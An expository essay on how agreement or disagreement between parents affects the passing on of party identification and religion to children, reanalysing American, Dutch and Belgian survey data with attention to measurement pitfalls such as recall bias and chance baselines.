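# How agreement between parents affects the passing on of party, religion and values, and whether contradictory AI training data works the same way

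## Mixed homes and how to measure what they pass on

Children tend to grow up to share the party, the religion and many of the attitudes of the people who raised them. Political scientists and sociologists have studied this since at least the 1950s, mostly in the United States, and it is now close to textbook knowledge that parents pass these on most reliably when they agree with each other. In 1974 the political scientists M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi, using a 1965 study of American high-school seniors and their parents, concluded that parental agreement mattered more than any other single factor for political continuity between generations. Iyengar, Konitzer and Tedin, who repeated parts of the 1965 study half a century later, report in *The Home as a Political Fortress* that Jennings and later co-authors reaffirmed the claim in 2009 and 2016.

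The effect of disagreement between parents is harder to establish. Some of the apparent loss in transmission occurs because a child cannot follow both a Democratic mother and a Republican father. Some may occur because people who marry across party or religious lines differ from those who don't. Only the remainder could be caused by the contradiction itself. The same question arises for language models, AI systems that learn by predicting text, because their training text comes from a vast number of sources that contradict one another.

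### Terms

Transmission means that a child comes to hold a parent's party, religion or attitude because of that parent. A match is evidence of transmission but doesn't prove it. A parent and child who both vote Republican may both have been influenced by their town or church, and some researchers argue that genes play a part. Fidelity is how closely a learner's eventual views match those of a given source.

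Parents agree if they share the party, religion or position that a study measures. A home is mixed if the two parents differ on it, including when one has a religion or party and the other has none. Parents in mixed homes don't necessarily argue about their differences. In Pew Research Center's *One-in-Five U.S. Adults Were Raised in Interfaith Homes*, which draws on a 2014 survey, nearly three-quarters of those whose parents had different religious backgrounds said their parents disagreed little, if at all, about religion.

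Older research mostly compared the parent's answer with the child's and counted a match as transmission. Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, split the process into two steps. The child first forms a belief about what the parent's view is, then accepts or rejects that view. In their example, a Republican couple has two Republican children. One knows that the parents are Republicans and wants to be like them. The other wrongly thinks they are Democrats and becomes a Republican to be different. Comparing answers would count both children as cases of transmission, though only the first adopted the parents' party from them.

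This perceive-then-adopt model matters for mixed homes because disagreement could interfere at either step. Parents who disagree may leave a child unsure what each of them thinks, or the child may know both views and be free to choose. Ojeda and Hatemi tested the model on two American family surveys, one from 1988 and one from 2006 and 2008, in which children reported their own party and what they thought their parents' party was. In the 1988 data, 46.5% of children both knew their mother's party and shared it, 23.3% knew it and rejected it, and about 30% had it wrong. Transmission therefore failed more often than it succeeded, if success requires the child to know the parent's party as well as share it. These figures combine children whose parents agreed with children whose parents differed.

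### How common mixed homes are

In the 1965 study, 13.0% of couples paired a Democrat with a Republican. Iyengar and colleagues surveyed 559 couples in 2015 and found 5.8%. The share pairing a partisan with an independent fell only from 13.8% to 12.7% (by subtraction), so nearly all of the decline in mixed couples was among Democrat-Republican couples. The decline may be steeper than these figures suggest, because the 1965 couples all had children of about seventeen and had had many years to become more alike.

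Other counts differ, mostly because of how they were made. *Mixed partisan households and electoral participation in the United States* (Hersh and Ghitza, 2018) used voter registration records for 18.3 million couples, defining a couple as a man and a woman at one address with the same surname and an age gap of no more than fifteen years. Two surveys asked one spouse about both partners: the Voter Study Group's *'Til Death Do Us Part(isanship)* (2020) and the American Family Survey, analysed in the Institute for Family Studies' *Marriages Between Democrats and Republicans Are Extremely Rare*. The newest figure, in the University of Michigan's *Love aligns* (2024), comes from a study of more than 4,000 people.

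| Source | Year | Source of each spouse's party | Any difference | Democrat with Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iyengar and colleagues | 1965 | each spouse | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Iyengar and colleagues | 2015 | each spouse | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Hersh and Ghitza | 2018 (published) | registration records | 29% | 9% |
| Voter Study Group | 2019 | one spouse for both | not given | 6% |
| Institute for Family Studies | 2020 | one spouse for both | 21% | 3.6% |
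| University of Michigan | 2024 (published) | not given | 23% | under 8% |

Most of the spread in the "any difference" column probably comes from how the studies count independents. Iyengar and colleagues also used voter files, covering 18.6 million couples, and found 19.5% mismatched, compared with Hersh and Ghitza's 29%. They first used primary voting and other signs to assign independents who lean toward a party to that party, while Hersh and Ghitza left them as independents. If a husband registers as an independent but always votes as his Republican wife does, Hersh and Ghitza would count the home as mixed and Iyengar and colleagues would count it as agreeing. It is hard to call either count wrong, but the choice affects any study of what mixed homes pass on.

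The American trend does not necessarily hold elsewhere. Chowdhury (2024) reports in *Australians are more likely to have partners who don't share their political views* that politically mismatched couples in Australia have become more common since 1996, by around 9% across all generations.

Religiously mixed homes are more common than Democrat-Republican ones, and they seem to be becoming more so. About one in five American adults told Pew in 2014 that they grew up in a religiously mixed home. Roughly half of them had parents with two different religions, and the rest had one parent with a religious affiliation and one without. The share from mixed homes rose from 13% in the oldest generations to 19% among Baby Boomers, 20% in Generation X and 27% among Millennials. Pew treated all Protestants as one religion. If it had counted couples such as a Methodist and a Lutheran as mixed, the group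 would have included another 6% of adults.

PRRI's newer survey, *Family Religious Dynamics and Interfaith Relationships* (2024), found a similar total, with 21% of Americans saying that their parents or guardians came from different religious backgrounds. Estimates for current couples differ more. Pew Research Center's *Religious intermarriage* (2025) reports that 26% of married adults have a spouse of another religion, up from 25% in 2014, as do 38% of unmarried people who live with a partner. PRRI's figure for the two groups combined is 17%. Pew compared respondents' own religion with the religion they gave for their spouse. If PRRI instead asked directly whether the partner's affiliation was different, a lapsed Catholic with a Catholic wife might well have answered no, which could account for much of the gap.

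### Asking the parents, or asking the child about them

Researchers can learn a parent's party, religion or values in two ways. They can interview parent and child separately and compare the answers, as the 1965 study did, or they can ask only the grown child about the parents, as Pew and PRRI did. The second method is cheaper and can include people whose parents have died.

Recall tends to make families look more alike than they were. An adult who never quite knew what his father believed may assume his father shared his own view. A daughter who has left her mother's church may remember her mother as less devout than she was. Some children also adopt the party they mistakenly think a parent supports, so the two match by the child's account but not by the parent's.

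Ojeda and Hatemi's figures give a rough estimate of this effect. In the 1988 survey, 65.0% of children held the party they believed their mother held, which is the rate a study based on recall would give. Interviewing mothers and children separately would give a rate between 46.5% and 58.2%, depending on how many of the children who misread their mother's party and rejected the one they thought she held happened to choose her real party. Recall therefore adds between 6.8 and 18.5 percentage points.

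The error is larger where parents differ. Ojeda and Hatemi correlated the child's party with each parent's, first using the parent's own answer and then the child's report of the parent's party. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Parent's own answer | Child's account of the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers, agreeing parents | .48 | .58 |
| Mothers, mixed homes | .21 | .41 |
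| Fathers, agreeing parents | .48 | .55 |
| Fathers, mixed homes | .09 | .36 |

For fathers, the correlation is .39 lower in mixed homes than in agreeing homes when it is based on the fathers' own answers, but .19 lower when it is based on the children's accounts. For mothers, the drops are .27 and .17. A study that relies on recall will therefore probably understate the drop. The children's accounts show a smaller drop here even though homes were sorted by the parents' own answers. A study based only on recall would also have to sort homes by the children's accounts, so a child who misremembers the father's position can put the family in the wrong group.

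Faulty memory may not explain the whole gap. Ojeda and Hatemi read it as support for their model, in which children act on what they believe about their parents. If so, those beliefs should predict a child's party better than the parents' actual party does. In their regression, a one-standard-deviation shift in the child's belief about the mother went with a 15-point rise in the chance that the child usually supports Democrats, while the same shift in the mother's own answer went with a 1-point rise. But children who chose a party first and then assumed their mother shared it would produce the same pattern, and a single round of interviews cannot distinguish the two explanations.

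Separate interviews also have a timing problem. The children in Ojeda and Hatemi's 1988 mother-child pairs were 35 on average, so their mothers were reporting their own party long after the children had grown up. Spouses who support different parties are especially likely to have changed party in the meantime. The Voter Study Group followed the same people from 2011 to 2019, and about 28% of those in Democrat-Republican marriages changed their party identification. Some parents who disagreed when their child was ten therefore agree by the time they are interviewed.

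Two parents may also describe the same home differently. In Pew's 2014 data on couples in which one spouse had a religion and the other had none, 82% of the religious spouses said their child was being raised in a religion. Only 16% of them said the child was being raised with no religion, compared with nearly four in ten of the spouses who had none.

### The 50% ceiling

The usual measure of fidelity is the pair match rate, the share of parent-child pairs who hold the same position, with each parent counted separately. In mixed homes this rate is capped, regardless of how well the parents transmit their positions.

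Suppose there are 100 families with one child each, in which the mother is a Democrat, the father is a Republican, and the child copies one parent exactly. Each child matches one parent but not the other, so 100 of the 200 parent-child pairs match, a rate of 50%. The rate is the same no matter how many children copy their mothers and how many copy their fathers. In 100 families where the parents agree and the children copy just as exactly, all 200 pairs match, and the rate is 100%. The rate doubles even though every child in both groups copies a parent exactly.

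The rule is easy to write down. Let *m* be the share of children in mixed homes who hold the mother's position, *f* the share who hold the father's, and *n* the share who hold neither. The three add up to 1, and the pair match rate is

(*m* + *f*) / 2 = (1 − *n*) / 2.

Among Pew's respondents from religiously mixed homes, for instance, 48% had their mother's religion, 28% their father's and 24% neither parent's, which gives a pair match rate of 38% out of a possible 50%. The formula can also be used to check published figures. Using voter files, Iyengar and colleagues report a 39.4% transmission rate for parents who differ and, in a footnote, that 25.4% of children agree with neither parent. But if 25.4% agree with neither, the formula gives a rate of 37.3%. The difference is small, but it means the two published figures cannot come from exactly the same set of pairs.

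### The neither rate and chance

That footnote figure is the neither rate, the share of children who hold neither parent's position. It is the better measure for comparing the two kinds of home because it has no artificial ceiling, and a child who copies one parent exactly counts as a success in either kind. However, it is also biased, in the opposite direction.

Suppose a child picks at random from three equally popular positions. The child ends up with neither parent's position one time in three if the parents disagree, and two times in three if they agree. Mixed homes look better on this measure only because the parents hold two of the three positions between them instead of one.

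Suppose some children copy a parent and the rest choose at random, uninfluenced by their parents. Two-thirds of the random choosers count as "neither" in agreeing homes, but only one-third do in mixed homes. If parents had equal influence in both kinds of home, the neither rate in mixed homes should therefore be half that in agreeing homes. A study that found a rate of 20% in both would be wrong to conclude that disagreement makes no difference, because that rate would mean that 30% of children in agreeing homes chose at random, compared with 60% in mixed homes.

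The chance level also shifts because real positions are not equally popular. In a population of 40% Democrats, 40% Republicans and 20% independents, a child whose party is drawn at random matches neither parent 20% of the time if the parents are a Democrat and a Republican, 40% if they are a Democrat and an independent, and 60% if both are Democrats. The measure does not work for questions with only two answers, because parents who differ hold both of them and the neither rate is always zero.

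### Three ways two influences might combine

Even a fair measure has to be compared with what a mixed home would produce if disagreement did no harm. That benchmark depends on which of three rules describes how the two parents' influences combine.

Parents' influences might add up, so that two parents who agree have twice the effect of one. They might instead average, so that the child absorbs the overall view in the home, and one parent alone has as much effect as two who agree. Or contradiction might reduce what is passed on by more than averaging would, for example because a child who hears two incompatible accounts trusts both of them less.

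The table below uses invented figures for three positions, A, B and C. Without parental influence, 30% of children would hold A, 30% B and 40% C. When both parents hold A, 80% of children hold A, 10% B and 10% C. When both parents hold B, 10% of children hold A, 80% B and 10% C. Each entry is the percentage of children who hold A, except in the last row.

| Home | Influences add | Influences average | Average, plus harm from contradiction |
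|---|---|---|---|
| Two A parents | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| A lone A parent | 55 | 80 | 80 |
| One A parent, one B parent | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| Two B parents | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither rate in the mixed home | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The benchmark is the midpoint between the results for children of two A parents and children of two B parents, which is 45% A in this example. A mixed home that produces 45% A is 35 points below a home with two A parents, but this gap doesn't require any harm from disagreement, because half of the influence in the mixed home favors B. Most studies report only the gap between agreeing and mixed homes, which can't show whether contradiction weakens transmission. Only a shortfall below the midpoint is evidence that it does.

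In this example, the mixed home comes out at 45 whether influences add or average, so telling the two apart requires comparing lone parents with couples who agree. If influences add, a lone A parent passes on A clearly less often than two A parents do (55 against 80). If they average, the lone parent passes it on just as often. Not all published tables allow this comparison. Pew, for example, grouped adults raised by a single parent, 14% of its sample, with those whose two parents shared a religion. Lone parents also differ from couples in money and time, so a weaker result for them would not prove that influences add.

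A shortfall below the midpoint can also arise because one parent has more influence. If 35% of children from mixed homes end up A and 55% end up B, A is 10 points below its midpoint but B is 10 points above, so the B parent probably had more influence. Pew's figures of 48% for the mother's religion and 28% for the father's suggest that influence is often unequal. Harm from contradiction should instead push both parents' positions below their midpoints and leave more children in C, as in the last column of the table. Weak conviction could do that too, and people in mixed marriages are on average less devout than those who married within their faith.

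This check doesn't work when there are only two possible outcomes, such as attending church or not, because any loss for one side is a gain for the other. If the children of one churchgoing and one non-churchgoing parent attend less than the midpoint predicts, the contradiction may have weakened the churchgoer's influence, or the other parent's example may have been more persuasive.

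## Party identification when parents agree and when they differ

For the 1965 study behind Jennings and Niemi's conclusion, interviewers questioned 1,669 high-school seniors and, separately, one or both of their parents. Parents and children resembled each other less than earlier studies based on recall had suggested, and the resemblance varied widely by topic. In *Politics Across Generations*, Jennings, Stoker and Bowers (2001) report that it was stronger when the attitude concerned something concrete and emotionally charged, such as a party, when the parents cared about it, when the child perceived their views correctly, and when the parents agreed with each other, which "increased substantially the fidelity of transmission".

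That working paper became an article in 2009, which includes a direct test. Jennings, Stoker and Bowers used 430 families from 1965 with answers from mother, father and child, and another 539 from 1997, when the original seniors had teenage and adult children. They picked one parent at random from each family and compared how well that parent's answers predicted the child's when the spouse agreed and when the spouse didn't. On every measure, the parent's apparent influence was lower when the spouse disagreed. The article reports this result only in the text, without a table.

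Because of the 50% ceiling, influence measured this way has to fall when parents differ. Only the size of the fall could show whether anything besides arithmetic contributes to it, so without the figures the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What the voter files add

Iyengar and colleagues used addresses, ages and other details in American voter files to identify 4.1 million parent-child pairs in states where people register by party. Parent and child had the same party in 78.6% of the pairs, compared with 74.2% in their own 2015 survey and 68.6% in the 1965 study. Among the voter-file families, the rate was 85.6% when the parents agreed and 39.4% when they differed.

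The gap is 46.2 percentage points, and the ceiling accounts for nearly all of it. Children in agreeing homes took the shared party 85.6% of the time. If children in mixed homes had sided with one parent or the other just as often, their pair match rate would have been 42.8%. That is 42.8 points below the rate in agreeing homes, which leaves 3.4 points of the gap.

The share of children with neither parent's party, which Iyengar and colleagues report in a footnote as a check, suggests a much larger difference. It is 10.5% when parents agree and 25.4% when they differ. (The 85.6% match rate for agreeing parents would leave 14.4%, not 10.5%, so here too the two figures must come from somewhat different sets of pairs.) If parental influence were equal in both kinds of home and the three positions were equally popular, the share in mixed homes should be half that in agreeing homes, or about 5%,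 but the actual share is nearly five times that.

These rates are easier to compare under the simple model in which each child either copies a parent or picks at random. In agreeing homes, 10.5% of children have neither parent's party, which implies that about 16% picked at random. In mixed homes, the rate is 25.4%, which implies about 76%. These estimates change little, to about 18% and 75%, with more realistic party shares of 40% Democrats, 40% Republicans and 20% independents, and with mixed couples divided as in the 2015 survey.

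The 76% figure isn't literal, because the model assumes that children who ignore their parents choose at random. Real children also pick up the politics of their town, their friends and their church. In homes where the parents agree, those influences often point the same way as the parents do, and the model counts all of that as copying. Spouses who register with different parties may also care less about politics than spouses who register together, in which case their children had less to copy. Still, the ceiling can't explain why children in mixed homes end up outside both parents' parties far more often than they would if each followed one parent as faithfully as other children follow two.

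### The 1965 puzzle

Iyengar and colleagues conclude that parental agreement made no difference to transmission in 1965 and became important only later, as the parties polarized. Among the 430 families with mother, father and child in 1965, 24.7% of children whose parents differed held neither parent's party, compared with 23.5% of children whose parents agreed. Their conclusion seems incompatible with half a century of research. The 2009 article also used 430 families from the same study, yet it found that a spouse's disagreement reduced a parent's influence on every measure.

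Both findings can be true of the same children. If 23.5% of children with agreeing parents hold neither parent's party, a randomly picked parent matches the child 76.5% of the time. In mixed homes, 75.3% of children match one parent, so a randomly picked parent matches only 37.7% of the time. The 2009 article compared children with one parent at a time and found a large drop, whereas Iyengar and colleagues counted a match with either parent and found no drop.

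Because of chance, though, their conclusion doesn't follow from the equal rates. If agreement had made no difference in 1965, the neither rate in mixed homes should have been around 12%. About 27% of the couples in that study differed, which makes roughly 115 mixed families. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 33%, all of which is well above 12%.

| | Agreeing parents | Differing parents |
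|---|---|---|
| Neither rate, 1965 interviews | 23.5% | 24.7% |
| Neither rate, recent voter files | 10.5% | 25.4% |
| Implied share choosing at random, 1965 | 35% | 74% |
| Implied share choosing at random, voter files | 16% | 76% |

The two bottom rows use the same model with three equally popular positions. On this reading, parents who agreed were already much better at passing on their party in 1965 than parents who differed. Parents who agreed later became even better at it, while parents who differed did not change. Iyengar and colleagues are right that agreement matters more now than it did, but it already mattered in 1965.

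They suggest, plausibly, that clearer party labels contributed to the improvement. In 1965, 26% of children with a partisan parent placed that parent in the opposite party, compared with only 4% in their 2015 survey. Clearer labels would help children more in homes where the parents agree, because those children need only see the shared party to copy it, while children in mixed homes would see the conflict more clearly. But the comparison over time is rough because the 1965 figures come from interviews and the recent ones from registration records.

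### Does an inherited party last longer?

These figures all measure the child only once, usually early in adult life, and a party picked up at home might not last long after the child leaves. Jennings and colleagues could track this because they interviewed 935 of the original seniors again in 1973, 1982 and 1997, when they were about fifty. Their resemblance to their parents fell between 1965 and 1973, but much less after that. On the subjects where parent and child had been most alike at first, clear traces of the resemblance remained at fifty. Those who had entered adulthood without a strong influence from their parents changed their attitudes more, especially in their early adult years.

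German data support the same conclusion. Political scientists have long argued about whether party identification is an emotional attachment that children acquire from their parents and tend to keep for life (the traditional view) or a running tally that people update as parties do well or badly (the revisionist view). Kroh and Selb (2009), in *Inheritance and the Dynamics of Party Identification*, thought that each view might be right about different people. They used a German household survey that asked young adults and their parents about their party every year from 1984 to 2007. They found that young people who had adopted a parent's party behaved more as the traditional view predicts, while the others behaved more as the revisionist view predicts.

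A party identification learned from parents who agree may well last longer. Agreeing homes produce more children who inherit a party, so they should produce more lasting partisans. But both studies sort people by whether they inherited their parents' politics, not by whether the parents agreed, so they don't test this directly. A daughter who became a Democrat like her mother while her father stayed a Republican might hold her party more firmly because she had to choose it. Or she might find it easier to leave because she has always known that a reasonable person could vote the other way. To find out, researchers would have to compare daughters like her with daughters of two Democrats who started out equally attached to the party.

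### Whether mixed homes produce independents

Children of mixed homes who follow neither parent may be avoiding parties altogether. This idea goes back to the American voting studies of the 1940s, in which Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues found that people under pressure from opposing sides more often had no political preference. A child with a Democratic mother and a Republican father might be confused or avoid taking sides to keep the peace.

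Smith and Wang (2025), in *House party?*, expected to find this in Florida. Their conference paper uses the state's 2014 voter file and covers 224,271 households with at least one registered voter aged 18 to 20 and at least one of parental age, 35 to 60. They could not confirm who was related to whom. They estimated how the youngest voter's registration (Democrat, Republican or no party) was related to the party mix of the parent-aged adults. Compared with homes where none of the parent-aged adults had a party, the youngest voter was 20 percentage points more likely to be a Democrat and 16 points less likely to have no party where all of those adults were Democrats, and 29 points more likely to be a Republican and 17 points less likely to have no party where all were Republicans.

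These estimates can't show whether disagreement itself has an effect, because the model has no separate term for it and only adds up the effects of the Democratic share and the Republican share. A household with one Democrat and one Republican therefore comes out about as unlikely to produce a voter without a party as a household with two Democrats or two Republicans, whether or not that is true of real households. A household with one Democrat and one adult without a party comes out about halfway between a household with two Democrats and one where neither adult has a party. The printed z-scores for these effects, which compare each estimate with its margin of error, are also all below 1. Effects this large in a sample this size should have z-scores many times higher, so the paper probably contains an error, and the effect sizes need checking before anyone relies on them.

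A 2014 poll separates homes where the parents shared a party from homes where they differed. Anzalone Liszt Grove Research, a campaign polling firm, surveyed 7,304 registered voters online about their own party and the party they thought their parents had, and described the poll in HuffPost. The last column below covers everyone outside the two parties, including people who gave some other answer as well as independents.

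| Parents | Democrat | Republican | Neither party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Democrats | 62% | 12% | 26% |
| Two Republicans | 11% | 62% | 27% |
| Midpoint of the two | 36.5% | 37% | 26.5% |
| One of each | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Democratic mother, Republican father | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| Republican mother, Democratic father | 33% | 35% | 32% |

On these figures, mixed homes produce no extra independents. Children of one Democrat and one Republican were outside both parties 26% of the time, almost exactly midway between the rates for children of two Democrats and children of two Republicans. The share who became Democrats was above its midpoint by about as much as the share who became Republicans was below its own. If contradiction between parents weakened the passing on of party, both shares should have been below their midpoints.

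Mothers seem to have had more influence than fathers. Averaged over the two kinds of mixed couple, 43% of children had the mother's party and 29.5% the father's. Other evidence is less consistent. Ojeda and Hatemi also found higher correlations for mothers in mixed homes, but Smith and Wang cite research on German households in which mothers often dominate while children are young, then lose influence during adolescence.

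The poll is weak evidence, however. Only 9% of respondents, or about 650 people if everyone answered, said their parents belonged to opposite parties, and the respondents were whoever happened to take short surveys on websites. They also reported their parents' parties from memory, so the poll could miss some independents whose parents did belong to opposite parties. An independent who was never sure of his father's party may well remember him as an independent too, which would remove the family from the Democrat-Republican group.

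A better test comes from a Dutch study, *De invloed van vaders en moeders op de politieke-partijvoorkeur van hun kinderen* (Nieuwbeerta and Wittebrood, 1994). It tested the hypothesis that children whose parents preferred different parties more often had no party preference, and that this became more common the further apart the parents' parties stood. The data came from a 1991 national survey of pupils in the two more academic tracks of Dutch secondary school, mostly aged 15 to 17. The pupils said which party they would vote for that day and which parties their parents preferred. Among the 5,148 pupils analysed, 4% of those whose parents agreed had no preference, as did 4% of those whose parents differed. Nieuwbeerta and Wittebrood concluded that their hypothesis was wrong.

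The sample is large and the test is the right one, but only 4% of pupils have no preference, which leaves little variation to explain. More seriously, 37% of the 10,248 pupils surveyed gave no information about their parents' parties. Nieuwbeerta and Wittebrood thought this loss was unlikely to affect their conclusions because they had not selected pupils by the pupils' own preferences. But if disagreement leaves a child confused about what the parents think, many of the confused children were probably in that 37%. There is also a faint hint in their table that wide disagreement matters. Among the 185 pupils with one parent who supported Labour and one who supported either the Christian Democrats or the right-wing Liberals, about 7% (around 13 pupils) had no preference.

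### More than two parties

Parents may find it harder to pass on a party in a country with many parties. In the University of Amsterdam's *Dutch adolescents are more politically independent than often assumed* (2025), the political scientist Linet Durmuşoğlu says this is because Dutch parties rise and vanish quickly, so parents often switch and are less likely to have a lifelong party. An adolescent may hear a parent support one party this year and another at the next election. *How parents in countries with multiparty systems shape the political beliefs* (Durmuşoğlu, 2023) suggests that children more durably inherit a position on the left-right scale, which tends to stay the same when party preferences change.

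She and three colleagues tested this in a three-year survey of 751 pairs of Dutch adolescents, aged 14 to 20, and their parents. They found that parents' party preference directly predicted the adolescent's. Parents also passed on their left-right position and their views on particular issues, which in turn shaped the adolescent's party preference. Adolescents' positions also affected their parents' party preferences. Her doctoral thesis, *Navigating a complex landscape* (2025), argues from this work that studies of the family should look at a wider range of political orientations than party alone.

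If children inherit a side as well as a party, then parents who vote for different parties on the same side should contradict each other little or not at all. Durmuşoğlu's summary of the studies reports no comparison between homes where parents agree and homes where they differ. The older Dutch survey allows that comparison because Nieuwbeerta and Wittebrood published the children's preferences for every combination of mother's and father's party.

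Overall, 71% of the pupils whose parents agreed took the shared party. When parents differed, 35% took the father's party and 38% the mother's. The pair match rate is therefore 71% for agreeing parents and 36.5% for differing ones, but the share of pupils who took neither parent's party is similar, at 29% and 27%. Here too, the rates need correcting for chance. Pupils choosing a party at random, in proportion to its popularity in the whole sample, would miss an agreed party about 81% of the time and both of two differing parties about 62% of the time. This implies that 36% of pupils with agreeing parents, and 44% of those with differing parents, chose without regard to their parents' parties. The difference is far smaller than in the American voter files. Part of the reason may be that the pupils reported their parents' parties themselves, which makes the difference look smaller.

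There are also large differences between kinds of mixed home, which the average does not show. The table below, calculated from their figures, covers the seven most common combinations. Labour and GreenLeft were the parties of the left, Democrats 66 (D66) a centrist party, and the Christian Democrats and the Liberals (VVD) the main parties of the right. Distance is the gap between the two parties on a left-right scale, using the average position of the pupils who supported each. The midpoint here is for the two parties combined.

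| Parents' parties | Pupils | Distance | Chose either parent's party | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and D66 | 191 | 0.4 | 77% | 79% |
| Labour and GreenLeft | 120 | 1.0 | 62% | 67% |
| Christian Democrats and VVD | 297 | 1.0 | 76% | 76.5% |
| Christian Democrats and D66 | 182 | 1.0 | 82% | 85.5% |
| Labour and Christian Democrats | 133 | 1.4 | 50% | 63.5% |
| D66 and VVD | 137 | 2.0 | 90% | 84% |
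| Labour and VVD | 52 | 2.4 | 43% | 63% |

When one parent supported the Christian Democrats and the other the VVD, 37% of the 297 pupils chose the Christian Democrats and 39% the VVD, almost exactly the 38.5% and 38% that averaging predicts. Parents' disagreement between these two parties of the right did not measurably reduce how often their children chose one of them. Children whose parents were split between Labour and GreenLeft chose those parties slightly less often than averaging predicts, but with 120 pupils the difference could easily be chance.

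The large shortfalls are in the two groups where one parent supported Labour and the other a party of the right. Only about half of these children chose either parent's party, well below the midpoint, and both parties fell short. Harm from contradiction would produce this pattern, but so would compromise. In homes split between Labour and the Christian Democrats, 30% of the children chose D66, which stood between the two parties on the left-right scale, compared with a midpoint of 22%. A child who heard both positions and settled in the middle would count as following neither parent, even though both had influenced her.

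The compromise explanation fits most of the table, since the shortfalls appear where D66 lay between the parents' parties and not where the parents supported neighbouring parties. Homes split between D66 and the VVD fit less well. The Christian Democrats stood between those two parties, yet the children stayed with their parents' parties more than averaging predicts. Perhaps children from secular homes did not see a religious party as a compromise. D66 was also unusually popular with young people in 1991, when 26% of the pupils preferred it, compared with 11% of their fathers and 14% of their mothers. Children who moved away from their parents' parties for any reason were therefore likely to choose D66.

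Nieuwbeerta and Wittebrood's own analysis used a model based on a similar idea, which treats the child of a mixed couple as a weighted average of the children of the two kinds of agreeing couple and estimates each parent's weight. Mothers and fathers had about equal weight overall, though fathers had more influence on sons and mothers had more on daughters.

The weak point of the Dutch table is still that pupils reported their parents' parties themselves, a problem that a Belgian survey avoids. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Intentions in a Multiparty Setting* (Hooghe and Boonen, 2014) used 2012 data on 3,426 Flemish adolescents of about 15, whose parents filled in questionnaires separately. Of these adolescents, 53.3% intended to vote for the same party as at least one parent, compared with about 72% of the Dutch pupils. The surveys also differ in country, year and choice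 of parties, but one would expect a gap in this direction if children overstate how much they resemble their parents.

Hooghe and Boonen don't separate agreeing parents from differing ones, but their figures allow a partial comparison. The 29.8% of adolescents who matched both parents must have had parents who agreed. The 23.5% who matched only one must have had parents who differed or a parent whose vote was missing. Setting missing answers aside, if 56% of couples agreed, adolescents in both kinds of home were equally likely to match at least one parent. If more couples agreed, adolescents whose parents differed were more likely to do so, though having two parties to match also made a chance match more likely.

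Whether two parents on the same side send one signal also depends on what their child perceives. *Puzzling parents?* (2023), Durmuşoğlu's second study of the Dutch adolescents, applied Ojeda and Hatemi's perceive-then-adopt model to both party and left-right position. Adolescents found it harder to identify a parent's left-right position than the parent's party. Once they had formed a belief about either, they adopted it at similar rates. Talking about politics with parents helped them perceive both, while their own political knowledge, engagement and level of education helped only with left-right position. An adolescent who follows politics may therefore recognise that a Labour mother and a GreenLeft father are both on the left, while one who doesn't may notice only that they vote for different parties.

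## Religion in same-faith and mixed-faith homes

Religion differs from party in that people can hold a religion and barely practise it. The son of a Catholic mother and a Protestant father may call himself Catholic but never go to Mass, or he may belong to no church but pray every night. A child's religion and how religious the child becomes are therefore separate outcomes, and most of the evidence on the two comes from different surveys.

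### Which religion the child holds

In spring 2015, Pew Research Center went back to 5,000 people from its 2014 survey and asked who had raised them and what religion, if any, those caregivers had. The table shows the respondents' own religion in 2015, as percentages of each row.

| Raised by | Protestant | Catholic | Other religion | None | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Protestants | 80 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 1,838 |
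| A lone Protestant | 75 | 4 | 3 | 18 | 319 |
| Two Catholics | 16 | 62 | 3 | 19 | 1,016 |
| A lone Catholic | 18 | 58 | 2 | 21 | 145 |
| Two "nones" | 29 | 7 | 1 | 63 | 200 |
| A Protestant and a Catholic | 38 | 29 | 7 | 26 | 339 |
| A Protestant and a "none" | 56 | 3 | 7 | 34 | 357 |
| A Catholic and a "none" | 20 | 32 | 5 | 42 | 159 |

Lone parents pass on their religion almost as often as couples who share a faith. Two Catholics pass on their religion 62% of the time and a lone Catholic 58%, a gap well within the margin of error for 145 people. For Protestants the figures are 80% and 75%. If parents' influences added up, the lone Catholic's rate should be about halfway between 62% and the share of children who would become Catholic without any parental influence. Even if that share were 20%, a high estimate since only 7% of children of two "nones" become Catholic, the lone Catholic's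 rate would be only 41%. The actual 58% is much closer to what averaging predicts.

Pew didn't ask whether parents had divorced or died, which weakens the comparison. A woman who says her Catholic mother raised her alone may have had a Catholic father who took her to Mass every other weekend. If many lone parents had an absent partner of the same faith, their results would resemble those of same-faith couples no matter how parents' influence combines.

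The figures for homes with one "none" are harder to explain away. A lone Catholic has a 58% chance of raising a Catholic, but a Catholic who raises a child with a "none" has a 32% chance. For Protestants, the chance falls from 75% to 56%. If a parent without a religion were merely a gap where a second religious influence might have been, these children should resemble the children of lone parents. They are much less likely to keep the religion, so the parent without one seems to count as an influence in the other direction. (Some of the difference may come from the religious parent, since people who marry a "none" are less devout on average.)

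The 32% is slightly below 34.5%, the midpoint between 62% and the 7% of children of two "nones" who become Catholic. It is closer to half of 62%, but that would be the right benchmark only if children of two "nones" never became Catholic. The same calculation works for all three kinds of mixed home.

| Parents | Outcome | Midpoint | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant and "none" | Protestant | 54.5% | 56% |
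| | None | 38% | 34% |
| | Neither parent's position | 7.5% | 10% |
| Catholic and "none" | Catholic | 34.5% | 32% |
| | None | 41% | 42% |
| | Neither parent's position | 24.5% | 26% |
| Protestant and Catholic | Protestant | 48% | 38% |
| | Catholic | 32% | 29% |
| | Neither parent's position | 20% | 33% |

Where one parent has no religious affiliation, averaging predicts the results to within four points, which is about as close as samples of this size allow. It fails for homes with one Protestant and one Catholic parent, where both religions are less common among the children than averaging predicts and a third of the children hold neither.

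Most of that third have no religion. Among children of a Protestant and a Catholic, 26% are "nones", compared with 13% of those with two Protestant parents and 19% of those with two Catholic parents. Unequal parental influence can't produce this result, because any weighted average of 13 and 19 falls between them. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the margin of error on the 26% is about five points, or slightly more after allowing for Pew's survey weighting.

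American children of a Protestant and a Catholic stay Christian less often than one would expect, given that their parents share a good deal as Christians. Of these children, 71% are Christians of some kind, compared with 84% of those with two Protestant parents and 79% of those with two Catholic parents. By contrast, Dutch teenagers whose parents supported different but neighbouring parties of the right stayed with those parties as often as averaging predicts.

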